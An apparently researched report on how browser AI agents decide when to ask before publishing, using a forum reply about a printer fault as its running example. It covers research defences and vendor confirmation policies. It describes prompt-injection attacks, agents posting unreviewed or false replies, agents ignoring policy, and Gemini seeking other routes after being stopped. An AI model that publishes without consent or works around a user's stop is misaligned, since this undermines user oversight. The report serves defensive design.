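A hint describes one tool, but the danger often comes from combining several. The developer Simon Willison uses the phrase "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can read private data, takes in untrusted content and can send information out. MCP makes this combination easy to assemble because users mix tools from several servers in one session. On the printer forum, a single account provides all three through its private messages, strangers' posts and reply box.

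Five open proposals would add new annotations or related features. GitHub and OpenAI wrote one together, on trust and sensitivity labels, after finding gaps when they ran MCP in their own products. With these labels, a client could treat a session as tainted once the agent had read untrusted text, and then require approval for any action that could send data out. On a forum, the agent would need approval for every post after opening its first thread. This rule would be stricter than most current practice, but it wouldn't rely on anyone spotting a malicious comment.

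### Typed actions and WebMCP

Most forums don't offer agents such tools, and clicks on their pages come without hints. In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Jiang, Xi and colleagues (2026) argue that websites should offer agents "typed actions" instead of clicks. They point out that what a click does depends on the page. On an airline's site, for example, a click may only open a calendar for choosing a departure date.

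A typed action is a named function with defined inputs and outputs. A forum could offer `post_reply`, with the thread and the text as its inputs. Its definition could also list what must be true before it runs, what will be true afterwards, and which policies apply. This would make confirmation prompts much better, because the harness could pause the `post_reply` call and show the user the thread and the exact text. The agent could no longer type and publish a reply in a single batch of clicks.

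Jiang and colleagues built actions of this kind for more than ten websites and report success on all of the more than 100 complex tasks they tried, such as ranking hotels in Anchorage by total distance from a set of museums. The result suggests that typed actions help agents finish tasks, but it is not evidence that policy labels would catch an unwanted post. The proposal also lets an agent return to ordinary clicks when no typed action fits, so a harness would still need a way to recognise a click on Post.

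#### WebMCP's current state

Developers can already try a version of this idea called WebMCP, which lets a web page offer tools directly to an agent in the browser. The tools can be JavaScript functions or ordinary HTML forms with extra labels, according to PPC Land's *Chrome 149 origin trial puts WebMCP in developers' hands at last* (2026). The printer forum could label its existing reply form instead of building a separate API.

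Puppeteer's *WebMCPAnnotation interface*, part of the documentation for a library that controls browsers, lists three annotations:

- `readOnly` is a hint that the tool changes nothing.
- `untrustedContent` is a hint that the tool's output may include text from third parties, with user-generated content as an example.
- `autosubmit` shows that the page's developer gave a form the attribute of that name.

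The second hint suits forums, since a tool that fetches a thread could flag the text to the browser as written by strangers. But as with MCP, no annotation marks an action as public. Judging by its name, `autosubmit` makes the browser send the form without waiting for the user to press the button. If so, the forum's developers would decide whether the user can review the reply before it is posted, unless the browser adds its own prompt.

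WebMCP is still an experiment. Google's Chrome team launched an early preview in February 2026 and opened a public trial with Chrome 149. Tiwari (2026) reports in *WebMCP in 2026* that the trial runs through Chrome 156, that Microsoft's Edge has the feature only behind a setting, and that Firefox and Safari have not committed to it. The specification is a draft from a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) community group, not a W3C standard. Its main programming interface has moved once, from `navigator.modelContext` to `document.modelContext`. Chrome for Developers (2026) still described WebMCP as "under active discussion and subject to change" in documentation updated on 7 October 2026.

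Forums may not be among the first sites to adopt it. Blink's *Intent to Experiment*, in which Chromium developers proposed the trial, lists online commerce and productivity as the kinds of site to be studied. But the design is still open enough for someone to propose a label for public writes. A discussion document from the W3C AI Knowledge Representation Community Group urges people to comment now, before browser implementations make the current design effectively permanent.

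### Chrome's origin sets

Chrome has another way to separate reading from writing, which needs no cooperation from the site. It works with origins. An origin is the combination of protocol, host name and port in an address, and for most purposes it corresponds to one website. Parker describes the full design, which sorts origins into two sets for each task:

1. The user gives Gemini, the model behind Chrome's agent, a task. The model proposes the origins it wants to use.
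2. A separate gating function decides which of them are relevant to the task. It doesn't see untrusted web content, so text on a page can't address it directly.
3. Chrome puts each accepted origin in one of two sets. The agent may only take in content from a read-only origin. On a read-writable origin it may also click and type.
4. When a page contains a frame from an origin in neither set, such as an advertisement, Chrome doesn't show that frame to the model.
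5. If the model wants to go to a new origin, another model checks that the origin is relevant before Chrome opens it. Chrome also runs this check when a page moves to a new origin by itself.

In the printer task, the manufacturer's support site could be read-only and the forum read-writable. The agent could then use the manual in its reply, but it couldn't fill in a form on the support site.

When Google published this design in December 2025, it had not built all of it. The first version tracked only the read-writable set, which limits where the agent can click and type but doesn't by itself limit what the agent can read.

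Later tests, run in late January and early February 2026, are consistent with this. Roesner and Kohlbrenner examined whether a malicious page could use a browser's agent to take data from another site embedded in it. They carried out the complete attack only on ChatGPT Atlas. They found the preconditions in Chrome with Gemini, so the attack could work there if a prompt injection succeeded. The finished two-set design should block such an attack when the embedded site is unrelated to the task, because the model would never see that site's contents.

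#### Why the forum is writable as a whole

Even the complete design would not separate reading a thread from posting in it, and neither would any other rule that works site by site. The forum's search page, threads, reply box, private messages and account settings normally share one origin. Chrome has to make that origin read-writable for the agent to post a reply, which also lets the agent type into every other box on the forum.

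Even a task that involves only reading may need a read-writable origin, because the agent may type into the forum's search box to look for an answer. On GitHub, millions of projects share one origin, so an agent with permission to click in one project can click in all of them. Another control has to stop the agent at the Post button, and Chrome's separate rules for confirming sensitive actions are meant to do that.

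### Nine actions on the printer forum

The table applies these distinctions to one site. The request types are those a conventional forum would likely use, but individual forums differ.

| Action | Likely request | Who can see the result | Can the user undo it? | Public write? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View a thread | GET | Usually nobody, though some forums list who is viewing | Nothing to undo | No |
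| Search | GET or POST | Nobody except the forum's operators | Nothing to undo | No |
| Autosaved draft | POST, sent in the background | Only the user | Yes | No |
| Vote on a post | POST | Everyone sees the total, and some forums show names | Usually | Yes |
| Follow a thread | POST | Usually only the user | Yes | Usually not |
| Private message | POST | The recipient | Rarely | Yes |
| Comment | POST | Every reader, and followers by email | Only in part, since copies remain | Yes |
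| Edit a post | POST or PUT | Every reader, sometimes with the old version | Usually, by editing again | Yes |
| Delete a post | POST or DELETE | Readers find the post missing | Sometimes, with a moderator's help | Yes |

Eight of the nine actions may use POST, including a search that changes nothing and a comment that goes out to every follower of the thread, so the harness can't use the method to decide which of them need a prompt. Autosaving a draft also produces a POST request while the agent is still typing. A harness that stopped every such request would interrupt the user over unfinished text that nobody else could see.

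A private message counts as a public write because someone other than the user receives it. Following is harder to classify. A forum may keep thread follows private but send a notification when the user follows another member, and it may label both buttons "Follow".

Under RFC 9110, the DELETE method only requests that the server disconnect an address from its content. The server may keep the content, so a user who asks an agent to delete a post shouldn't assume that the forum has erased it.

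Developers could write down the missing distinctions by hand for widely used sites. Someone who knew the printer forum's software could list the addresses that receive comments, edits, deletions, votes and messages. The browser could then hold any request to those addresses until the user approved it, and let searches and drafts through. This would work whether the model clicked a button, pressed Enter or opened an address directly. But somebody would have to update the list whenever the forum changed its software. On a forum without such a list, the agent has to work out from the page what a click will do.

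## Can a model tell what a click will do?

Clicking a button marked "Save" publishes an edit at once on many wikis, but on many blogging sites it stores a draft that only the author can see. The result can also vary within one site. If a user reopens a public blog post and corrects a sentence, Save may update the public version. On a wiki that checks newcomers' edits, Save may send the edit to a reviewer first.

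An agent often can't tell from a page's code what a click will do. The browser sends the text to the server, and what the server does with it depends on the account, its settings and the status of the page. The agent has to predict the result from indirect evidence, such as a menu set to "Public", a note beside the button, or a separate "Publish" button, which implies that "Save" does something else.

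### WebGuard's three levels of risk

*WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset for training and testing models to predict what an action on a website will do. Trained annotators spent up to an hour on each website looking for actions that changed something. They completed any earlier steps an action needed, such as filling in a form, then recorded the action with a screenshot and a label. They carried out an action only when they couldn't otherwise tell what it would do, and they could correct the label after seeing the result. Three reviewers then checked the labels.

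The dataset contains 4,939 actions from 193 websites. The shares below are approximate, because the published counts for the three labels add up to 4,956.

| Label | Meaning | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Trivial effects that the user can undo immediately | Typing a review without submitting it, searching | 32% |
| LOW | Minor, reversible effects on the user alone | Logging out, changing the language, adding an item to a cart | 46% |
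| HIGH | Significant or irreversible effects that may reach other people or carry legal, financial or ethical risk | Posting a public review, sending an email, deleting an account | 22% |

A public review is HIGH because it can affect other people and remains on the site after the session ends. It can't be LOW even if the user can delete it, since LOW covers only effects on the user. By the same reasoning, a reply in the printer thread would be HIGH and privately following the thread would be LOW. A "Like" fits neither definition well, because it is minor and easy to reverse but other people can see it.

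Annotators marked the actions that changed something, and everything else on the page was labeled SAFE by default. Any write they overlooked is therefore mislabeled as SAFE, which matters if the labels are used for training.

#### Scores before and after training

Zheng and colleagues gave each model the page, the proposed action and the three definitions, and asked for a label. The page came either as a screenshot or as the text outline that browsers provide for screen readers. Accuracy is the share of all actions that the model labelled correctly. High-risk recall is the share of HIGH actions that it labelled HIGH.

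They then fine-tuned several small models by training them further on part of the dataset. The table shows the results for one of these, Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Measure | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all tests | 37% | 80% |
| High-risk recall, all tests | 20% | 76% |
| Accuracy, social and entertainment sites | 38.3% | 75.2% |
| High-risk recall, social and entertainment sites | 22.3% | 66.8% |

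The last two rows are the most relevant to forums. They cover 1,669 actions on 39 sites of kinds that were not in the training data. The fine-tuned model still missed one in three HIGH actions on these sites, compared with about one in ten on unfamiliar sites of kinds it had trained on, such as shops. A developer who wants such a model to recognise posts should therefore include forums in its training data.

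Accuracy alone can be misleading because it doesn't show which kinds of actions a model mislabels. Without fine-tuning, OpenAI's o3 labelled more than 60% of the actions on social and entertainment sites correctly, but found fewer than 40% of the HIGH ones. In one of its two tests on these sites, GPT-4o-mini found 66.3% of the HIGH actions, almost as many as the fine-tuned model, but labelled only 21.3% of the LOW ones correctly. It probably called many minor actions HIGH, which would have meant asking the user for a lot of needless confirmations.

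All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't show how well a current model would do, but the mistakes are still useful to know. One model labelled a "Checkout" button HIGH, although it only opened the next page of the booking. The model also labelled ticking a box in a US passport application LOW. The box confirmed that the applicant had read the privacy terms, and ticking it would do nothing until the applicant submitted the form. A model could make the same mistake with "Reply" on the printer forum, which sounds like publishing but only opens an empty text box.

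### WebOperator's safe and destructive actions

*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) uses simple rules for a different purpose. Its agent tries one route through a website and returns to an earlier page if the route fails, so it has to identify which actions would make returning unreliable.

WebOperator treats an action as safe if it changes only temporary things, such as the scroll position or an open menu, and as destructive if it changes data that persists on the server or in the browser's storage. Posting a reply is destructive by this definition, but not by that of MCP's `destructiveHint`.

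Before acting, WebOperator applies these rules:

1. If the user isn't logged in, the action is safe.
2. A click on anything other than a button, such as a link, is safe.
3. A click on a button is safe if its label suggests navigation or a passing action ("back", "search", "refresh"), or if the button opens a pop-up.
4. A click on any other button may be destructive, and so may pressing Enter after filling in a field.

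After acting, WebOperator examines the HTTP requests that the action caused. A POST, PUT, DELETE or PATCH request confirms that the action was destructive, and WebOperator then stops trying to return to earlier pages.

Dihan and colleagues tested WebOperator's two checks on WebArena, a set of simulated websites that includes a forum and a code-hosting site. The second check confirmed only about 37% of the actions that the first had flagged, and the rest were false alarms. They accept this many false alarms because the first check's rules are fast and WebOperator only postpones the flagged actions. The false alarms would matter much more if WebOperator asked a person about each flagged action.

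Even the 37% is uncertain, because the second check relies on HTTP methods, so it counts a search sent by POST as destructive. The figure also leaves out writes that the first check let through. For example, some forums build their "Like" control as a link, which the second rule would pass as safe. "Save" would get a flag whether it stored a draft or published an edit.

The second check also comes too late to protect a forum user. By the time WebOperator examines the POST request, the reply is public.

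### Effect labels from page code

*What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, October 2026) presents INTACT, a system that labels effects from the page's code. Its 76 fixed rules list what each element can do, based on its HTML tag and attributes. For instance, a link can open another page, while clicking an ordinary heading does nothing. Another 14 rules adjust for context, so that text inside a link counts as clickable. The labelling doesn't use a model, so a comment can't change a label by misleading a model.

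The rules distinguish 13 effects, which Iqbal sorts into three groups:

- Local effects stay in the browser and are reversible. Choosing an option from a menu is one.
- External effects send something out of the browser. Nobody can recall a network request once the browser has sent it.
- Undetermined effects depend on things the label doesn't show. Submitting a form may only close a dialog, or it may send data to a server.

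These labels don't separate reading from posting. "Submit" applies to both a forum's search form and its reply form. Following a link also sends a request, so opening a thread can count as an external effect. Iqbal leaves it to a separate software layer to judge whether a request is, for example, a purchase. Recognising a forum post would require a similar layer.

INTACT's own plans show that the labels would do little to narrow down which steps need the user's approval. It planned 3,466 steps for 1,091 ordinary tasks. About 48% of the steps had external effects, 45% were undetermined (including steps that only read text), and 7% were local. A harness that asked before every external step would have interrupted the user about 1.5 times per task on average.

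#### When INTACT asks, and how well it works

INTACT instead decides when to ask by checking who put an element on the page. It asks the user before the agent acts on anything from a third party, such as an advertiser's script. It also shows the model one element at a time, and each decision applies only to that element. A comment that reads "Click the button below" can't cause that click, because the comment isn't in the model's input when it decides about the button.

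Iqbal inserted an attack into each of 1,091 real web pages and told the model to obey any instructions it found. This simulated an agent that attackers had completely misled. A conventional planner that saw the whole page followed 73.1% of the attacks. With INTACT's planner, 12.8% got through, and those could at most have produced a request for the user's consent. Without attacks, INTACT would not have interrupted the user on 979 of the 1,091 tasks.

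This protection raised the median planning time from 2.5 to 83 seconds, although Iqbal estimates that running the model calls in parallel would cut it to 12.5. A model acting as judge found that 3.7% of tasks lost functionality, but it assessed plans that nobody had carried out. The evaluation also didn't test whether the effect labels were correct.

INTACT would help less with the printer task. It trusts whatever the site's own server delivers, which on a forum includes both the strangers' comments and the Post button. Under its rules, it would click Post without asking. The model would also fill in the reply box without seeing the thread, so it couldn't base the reply on what other owners had said.

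### A correct click with an unrequested result

An agent can correctly predict that a button posts a reply and still overlook another effect of the click. Suppose the printer forum's reply form has a box, already ticked, marked "Also share on my linked social media account". The user asked for a reply in the thread, so Post is the right button. But if the agent leaves the box ticked, it will also publish the reply to the user's friends and colleagues.

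Yang, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *Before Acting, Change the State*, studied this kind of failure. Their main example is a checkout page where the shop has added a warranty that the customer didn't request. They built a defence called Veer, which works between the agent and the browser:

1. Veer uses a model to extract what the user authorised from the original request. Text on a website can't add to this.
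2. Before each action, it predicts the result from what the page shows, including ticked boxes, and from relevant facts on earlier pages.
3. If the user authorised the whole result, the action goes ahead.
4. If not, Veer plans how to remove the unauthorised part while keeping the agent's progress.
5. It makes the planned changes one at a time, checks that each has worked, and then lets the agent continue.

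On the printer forum, Veer should untick the box, check that the typed reply is still there and return control to the agent.

Yang and colleagues tested Veer on two collections of websites with manipulative designs. An "unwanted outcome" means the design succeeded, and a "safe completion" means the agent finished the task without an unwanted outcome.

| Test | Unwanted outcomes, no defence | Unwanted outcomes, Veer | Safe completions, no defence | Safe completions, Veer |
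|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrickyArena, one manipulative design (88 cases) | 29.5% | 4.5% | 60.2% | 85.2% |
| TrickyArena, several designs at once (68 cases) | 54.4% | 14.7% | 38.2% | 67.6% |
| WebDecept (315 cases) | 37.5% | 0.3% | 28.6% | 41.0% |

The scenario closest to the ticked box is one from WebDecept in which a shop adds a donation to the cart. The agent, running on GPT-5.6 Luna, went wrong in 37 of 45 cases without a defence and in none with the Veer defence. GPT-5.6 Luna is much newer than the models in WebGuard, so a recent model can still overlook what else a click will do.

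Yang and colleagues also found that Veer worked much better when it corrected the page than when it blocked the action. Task completion on the first test was 86.4% with correction and 51.1% with blocking. Similarly, an agent that refused to click Post whenever the sharing box was ticked would leave the user's reply unposted, even though unticking the box takes one click.

The tests covered shopping, news, music and health sites, but no forums. Veer also depends on what the site shows, so it will miss an account setting that automatically shares every reply if no page the agent visits mentions that setting.

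### The cost of each error

If the harness classifies a write as a read, the agent publishes something the user hasn't seen. If it classifies a read as a write, the user loses a few seconds to a needless prompt. The first error usually does more harm, but the second has many more chances to occur, because most clicks in a typical task are reads.

To decide whether to skip the prompt, the harness can compare the expected harm of skipping it with that of asking. Let *p* be the probability that a click publishes something, *M* the average harm from publishing it unseen, and *N* the harm from a needless prompt. The expected harm is *pM* if the harness skips the prompt and (1 − *p*)*N* if it asks, assuming the user would catch any problem. The harness should therefore ask whenever *p* is greater than *N* / (*M* + *N*).

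Users would have accepted most of the posts they didn't see, so *M* is lower than the harm from a bad post. Suppose the user would have stopped one post in ten, and each of those does as much harm as 1,000 needless prompts. Then *M* is 100 times *N*, and the threshold is about 1%, so the harness should ask even if a click is 98% likely to be harmless. For a private write such as following a thread, *M* might be only four times *N*, which gives a threshold of 20%.

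A low threshold can still produce too many prompts. In a task with 40 clicks, one of which publishes a reply, a model that catches 95% of writes and wrongly flags 5% of reads would show the user about two needless prompts. Over many such tasks, one reply in 20 would still go out without a prompt. Zheng and colleagues consider 95% recall intolerably low for payments and legal commitments. As needless prompts accumulate, the user may also become less attentive to the one that matters, which raises *N*.

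WebGuard gives the user a rougher version of this choice: the agent can pause for HIGH actions only, or for LOW ones as well. The second setting also catches HIGH actions that the model has mistaken for LOW, which are counted as misses in the recall figures. In a shop, the agent would have to ask before adding each item to the cart. The printer task involves few LOW actions, so the stricter setting would add few prompts there.

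### When the effect remains unclear

WebGuard's annotators could click a button to find out what it did and then correct the label. An agent can't do this with Post, because the test would itself publish the reply. When the effect of a click is unclear, the agent and its harness can take these steps instead:

1. Look for evidence that doesn't require the click, such as the visibility menu, the status of the post or the site's help page.
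2. Use another button with a clearer effect, such as "Save draft", if it does what the user needs.
3. If the effect is still unclear, ask the user and state the uncertainty: "This button may publish your edit immediately."
4. If the user doesn't answer, leave the button alone.

Veer similarly makes at most two attempts to settle each open question, and blocks the action if it still can't tell whether the user authorised the result. A custom element's behaviour comes from a script, so INTACT's harness won't click one unless the page declares what it does. On a forum, asking the user is usually better than stopping, since they may know what the button does or be willing to publish either way.

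But the harness shouldn't send every undetermined step straight to the user. INTACT's rules left nearly half of its planned steps undetermined, and many of those were harmless. Labels from page code are more useful for clearing clicks that can't send anything out of the browser. A model can then examine the remaining clicks in context, and the harness can ask the user about any that the model can't confidently identify as reads. If it's unclear whether "Save" on a wiki stores a draft or publishes, the harness should assume it publishes and show the user the edit first.

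## When do today's agents ask?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all publish rules for when their browser agents should stop and ask the user, and these rules differ widely on forum replies. In November 2026 OpenAI told developers to ask the user before every post. When Anthropic introduced Claude's browser extension in August 2025, it promised that the extension would ask before publishing, but a year later the default mode no longer required this. Google's rules cover forum replies without mentioning them specifically, and Microsoft's don't mention posting.

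The companies revise these rules every few months, so a rule may last only half a year. Agents also don't always follow the rules.

### OpenAI's three levels

On 4 June 2026, OpenAI's computer-use guide for developers sorted risky actions into three levels.

| Level | What has to happen | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-off | The agent stops and the user performs the step | The final step of changing a password; getting past a safety barrier such as an HTTPS warning or a paywall |
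| Always confirm | The agent asks immediately before the action | Sending, posting or submitting; deleting data; changing permissions or sharing settings; subscribing to notifications or unsubscribing; financial transactions; solving CAPTCHAs; running newly downloaded software; changing system settings; medical-care actions |
| Pre-approval | The agent can go ahead if the task explicitly allows it | Logging in to a site the user asked to visit; accepting browser permission prompts and "are you sure?" warnings; passing age checks; uploading, moving or renaming files; entering code that the model wrote; sending sensitive data for a use the user approved |

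The printer reply belongs to the second level. The full entry covers sending, posting, submitting "or otherwise representing the user to a third party". It is therefore not enough that the user originally asked the agent to reply if it found the answer. The rule applies even when the user has dictated the exact words and named the thread.

The levels don't always match how much harm an action could do. If following a thread turns on email notifications, the agent has to ask every time, as it would before a payment. It can upload a file without asking again if the task allowed it, but it still has to ask before publishing a reply with the file attached. If the user wants to delete an old post, the agent has to ask the user before deleting it, but doesn't need separate permission to accept the forum's own "Are you sure?" message.

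One of the guide's sample instructions, which OpenAI offers for developers to copy into an agent's prompt, is looser. It covers sensitive data and lets the agent post data without asking again if the user gave "narrow, specific consent" in the task. OpenAI may have meant only that the agent needn't ask twice about disclosing a serial number, and that it should still ask about the post. A developer who copied the sample and skipped the list would end up with a weaker rule.

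#### When to ask, and about what

OpenAI wants the agent to ask just before the risky step, which for the printer reply is the click on Post. If the reply included sensitive data, such as the user's phone number, the agent would have to ask earlier, before typing the number into the reply box, because OpenAI counts typing sensitive data into a form as sending it.

The prompt should explain the action, the risk and how the agent will use the data. For sensitive data, it should also name the recipient and the purpose. "Post this reply?" would not be enough if the reply contained a phone number that every visitor to the forum could read.

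An agent can ask about several actions in one prompt if they are all imminent and well defined. On the printer forum, it could ask once for permission to post a finished reply and follow the thread. That prompt couldn't also cover answers to follow-up questions, because nobody knows yet what the questions or answers will be.

OpenAI's rule counts only the user's own instructions as permission, so it also excludes text the user merely passes on. Suppose the user pastes in an email from the printer's manufacturer that asks owners to post their serial numbers on the forum. The email is still third-party content, so the agent needs the user's own instruction before it posts the number. If the user types the same request, the agent should treat it as what the user wants, even though it is risky, but it would still have to ask before posting.

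### How OpenAI moved its rules out of the model

OpenAI used to train a single confirmation policy into its computer-use models. According to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (5 March 2026), OpenAI instead trained GPT-5.4 to follow whatever written confirmation policy the model receives. In ChatGPT and the API, OpenAI now supplies that policy in the system message, which contains instructions that the model receives before the user's request. Developers can add their own policy in a separate developer message, and OpenAI's policy for high-risk actions applies alongside it.

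The change makes the rules easier to correct. If OpenAI discovered that its agents were voting on forum posts without asking, it could add a line to the system message instead of retraining the model. The change also lets the same model ask in one product and not in another. A company that runs its own support forum might let an agent post routine answers, while a company that sells a browser might require the agent to ask before each post.

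OpenAI does not list the high-risk actions in its description of the change, so it is unclear whether a developer could turn off the prompt before a public post. The new design could also let users set their own policy, such as a stricter one, but OpenAI did not offer that option in March 2026.

A written policy still depends on the model to follow it. By November, OpenAI was telling developers not to rely on that.

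#### What changed by November 2026

The 27 November 2026 copy of OpenAI's computer-use guide no longer contains the three lists. It tells developers to ask for approval before making changes, and its short list of safety rules mentions purchases, data transmission, destructive changes and other actions that are hard to reverse. A developer who read no further might conclude that OpenAI had dropped its rule about posting.

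OpenAI had moved the rule to a separate integration guide, which the guide links to. On 23 November, the integration guide still had all three levels, with the same actions as in June. Posting still always needed confirmation.

The new material is about who enforces the rules. OpenAI now tells developers that "The model's request to act is not user permission" and that the application has to decide whether to run an action, pause for approval or hand control to the user. Instructions to the model can support these checks but can't replace them. The integration guide applies this to two situations that matter on a forum:

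- **Several actions at once.** The application should run a batch only up to the first action that needs confirmation, such as the click on Post.
- **Scripts.** For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI recommends letting the model write short programs that control the browser. One program could open the thread, type the reply and post it. Checking only whether the program may start would be too coarse, so the developer should build the check into the functions that the program calls.

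If the user refuses, the application must also tell the model which actions ran and which didn't before the model continues. Otherwise the model might proceed as if the reply were already in the thread, or try to post it again.

An "approval" in this setup can come from code instead of a person. In one of OpenAI's code examples, the model fills in a form for a visitor's badge. A confirmation function allows it to type only the name "Mira" and click only one button, and no human sees a prompt. Another example, a booking demo, asks a person before it submits a reservation. A fixed rule works for the badge because the developer knows in advance exactly what the model should type, but a developer can't write such a rule for a forum reply that doesn't exist yet.

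### Claude in Chrome

#### The three modes

The 12 November 2026 copy of Anthropic's permissions guide describes three modes for its browser extension, Claude in Chrome. The first mode works differently depending on which side panel the user has. The newer panel runs as a session of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general work tasks. Users on Enterprise plans keep the older "classic" panel until an administrator enables the features the newer one needs.

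| Mode | Classic panel | Cowork panel |
|---|---|---|
| Manually approve | The user approves a plan, then Claude acts within it | The user approves each action |
| Automatically approve | Claude checks each action for safety and asks only when needed | The same; this is the default |
| Skip all approvals | Claude doesn't pause, and nothing checks its actions automatically | The same |

The guide names no default for the classic panel.

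"Manually approve" protects the printer user much better in the Cowork panel than in the classic panel. In the Cowork panel, Claude asks before every action, including clicking Post. In the classic panel, the user might approve a plan to open the forum, find a repair and reply to the thread. Because the plan includes posting, Claude could then publish the reply without asking again, and the user would have approved the reply before it was written.

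Each prompt in the Cowork panel offers "Allow all for this website" beside the option to allow one action. A user tired of approving scrolls and searches may allow everything long before there is a reply to review.

In Claude's automatic mode, a safety check blocks actions that look unsafe. Claude then tries a safer way or asks the user. If the blocks continue, it returns to asking about every step.

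#### How publishing lost its prompt

When Anthropic launched the Claude for Chrome extension as a pilot in August 2025, it announced that Claude would ask before taking high-risk actions such as publishing, making purchases or sharing personal data. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported the same rule on 27 August. An experimental "autonomous mode" kept some safeguards for "highly sensitive actions", according to Neowin's *Claude for Chrome can take actions on your behalf within the browser*, though these may or may not have included publishing.

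On 26 August 2026, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* announced that Claude could now act without the user approving every step. A separate model compares each action with the user's request and blocks it if the two don't match. Users can switch this off and go back to approving actions themselves.

Anthropic lists actions for which Claude needs the user's explicit permission in every mode. On 30 August 2026, the list had three: changing permission settings, granting authorisations and entering potentially sensitive information. Posting was not on the list. Neither was permanent deletion, which Claude was not allowed to do at all. By 12 November, Claude could permanently delete emails, files or messages with the user's explicit permission, but posting was still not on the list. Claude still could not make purchases or create accounts.

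These lists seem to conflict with the third mode, in which Claude supposedly never pauses to ask. The listed actions are most likely exceptions to that mode.

Anthropic bases the new default largely on better resistance to prompt injection. That is a reasonable argument about attacks, but attacks are only one reason to ask before posting. If a user requests a reply and the agent falsely writes "Cleaning the roller fixed mine", a check for attacks and for actions outside the request could easily let it through, because it is neither.

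Anthropic's own advice suggests it sees some of this risk. In the November guide, Anthropic tells users to stay close, or consider switching to manual approval, for work with real consequences, such as "messages sent as you." In May, Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) told developers to have their agents ask before submitting forms, sending messages or modifying data. Anthropic called this the most effective single protection against prompt injection, however well automatic classifiers perform. An agent built on that advice would ask more often than Claude in Chrome does by default.

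Anthropic's guidance also suggests that forums are a poor fit for the extension. On 7 July 2026, its safety page advised people to start with sites they trust and avoid those with user-generated content from unknown sources, which includes most public forums.

### Gemini in Chrome

In December 2025, before Google released its auto browse feature, Parker wrote that the agent would "try to pause" before purchases, messages and other consequential actions, and would then either get permission or ask the user to take the next step. He was more definite about two other prompts. Chrome requires confirmation before the agent opens any site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks. It also asks before it signs the agent in with a saved password.

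At launch in January 2026, Google's *The new era of browsing* gave posting on social media as an example of a task that Gemini would either confirm with the user or leave for them to complete. 9to5Google (2026) described only the second option, reporting on 28 January that users had to press the post button themselves.

By 26 August 2026, Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, a help page, had two lists of examples:

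- Gemini "may ask" the user to take over for finalising a financial transaction, accepting terms of service or creating an account.
- Gemini "aims to ask" for confirmation before starting a task, sending communications, modifying the user's data, submitting web forms, scheduling events, or opening sites with highly sensitive financial or health data.

Google had used the same lists in July, and its April description of confirmations already included sending communications as an example. Posting on social media is on neither list. A post could count as a communication, and most forums publish replies through a web form, so the printer reply should trigger a confirmation for either reason. The August page no longer makes clear whether the user or Gemini presses Post.

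"Submitting web forms" is also very broad. A forum's search box is usually a web form, so if Gemini applied the rule literally, it would ask before searching for the printer fault. Google probably doesn't intend this, but it doesn't explain which forms the rule covers.

Auto browse also asks at the beginning. Gemini shows the user a plan and starts work when the user clicks "Start Task". Unlike in Claude's classic panel, approving the plan isn't supposed to replace the later prompt. Google tells users that they are responsible for what Gemini does during a task, including its mistakes.

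The August page adds rules for Gemini Spark, an agent that can use auto browse among other tools. Spark asks before every task that involves browsing. If the user's computer becomes unavailable during the task, Spark may continue in a remote browser, but it has to stop there if a site requires a sign-in. Pressing Stop in Chrome's side panel ends the browsing, but Gemini may then look for another way to finish the task. To cancel the whole task, including any post it would make, the user has to press Stop in Spark's text box.

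### Copilot in Microsoft Edge

Microsoft's early rules mostly governed which sites the agent could use. Microsoft's *Considerations for Safe Agentic Browsing* (October 2025) described a preview with two settings. In Balanced mode, the agent could use the sites on Microsoft's list, and the user could approve others. In Strict mode, the user had to approve every site. OnMSFT reported in March 2026 that a test version of Edge had gained a third setting, Light.

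The preview could also stop mid-task to ask for permission in sensitive contexts such as email, banking and health. A second model checked for signs that the agent had drifted from its task. In Microsoft's example, the user saw a warning that Wikipedia might not be related to the task and could choose whether to continue. Such a prompt would help if a malicious page had sent the agent to Wikipedia. But if the user had asked the agent to correct a Wikipedia article, the site would be relevant, so there would be no drift to trigger a prompt before the agent published the edit.

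On 15 November 2026, Microsoft's help page for Browse with Copilot, the current consumer version, said that Copilot would ask for the user's "attention and supervision" when buying an item, booking a reservation, sending an email or deleting a calendar event. Microsoft had used almost the same examples in July 2025 for an earlier agent that ran in a remote browser. Neither list includes forum posts, comments or wiki edits. "Supervision" could mean approving the exact email or only watching while Copilot sends it.

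The workplace version of Copilot was still in limited preview on 19 October 2026. Microsoft says this version asks for confirmation before "sensitive actions" but doesn't define the term. Administrators choose which sites Copilot can use, so an employee's agent might be unable to open the printer forum.

### The printer reply in all four products

Suppose the user has signed in to the forum, and the agent has found the repair and written its reply.

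**OpenAI.** A product that follows the November 2026 guidance shows the user the reply and waits for approval, even if the user's request was very specific. OpenAI has said less about ChatGPT itself, whose policy is in a system message. That policy is probably at least as strict as OpenAI's advice to developers, but this isn't certain, since Anthropic's own default is looser than Anthropic's advice.

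In the default mode of Claude in Chrome's Cowork panel, no published rule generally requires Claude to ask before posting the reply. Claude will probably post it without asking because it matches the request. However, Claude would have to ask if the forum is one of the websites where it needs approval for every action, which Anthropic doesn't name, or if the reply includes potentially sensitive information, which might include a serial number. With manual approval, the Cowork panel asks before the click that posts the reply unless the user has already allowed all actions on the forum, while the classic panel may have asked only about the plan.

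**Gemini in Chrome.** The user approves the plan at the start. Google says only that Gemini "aims to" stop again before the reply is posted. It may then ask the user to confirm or tell them to press Post themselves.

**Copilot in Edge.** Copilot may ask to use the forum if the site seems unrelated to the task. Microsoft's rules don't make clear whether it asks again before posting. The reply is like an email because it sends the user's words to other people, but Microsoft doesn't name forums among the higher-risk kinds of site.

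The answers differ for other writes on the forum, even under the same rules. The table is based on the wording of the latest rules, not on tests of the products.

| Action | OpenAI's guidance (Nov 2026) | Claude, automatic mode (Nov 2026) | Gemini in Chrome (Aug 2026) | Copilot in Edge (Nov 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post a reply | Ask | No prompt required | Should ask | Not stated |
| Send a private message | Ask | No prompt required | Should ask | Stated only for email |
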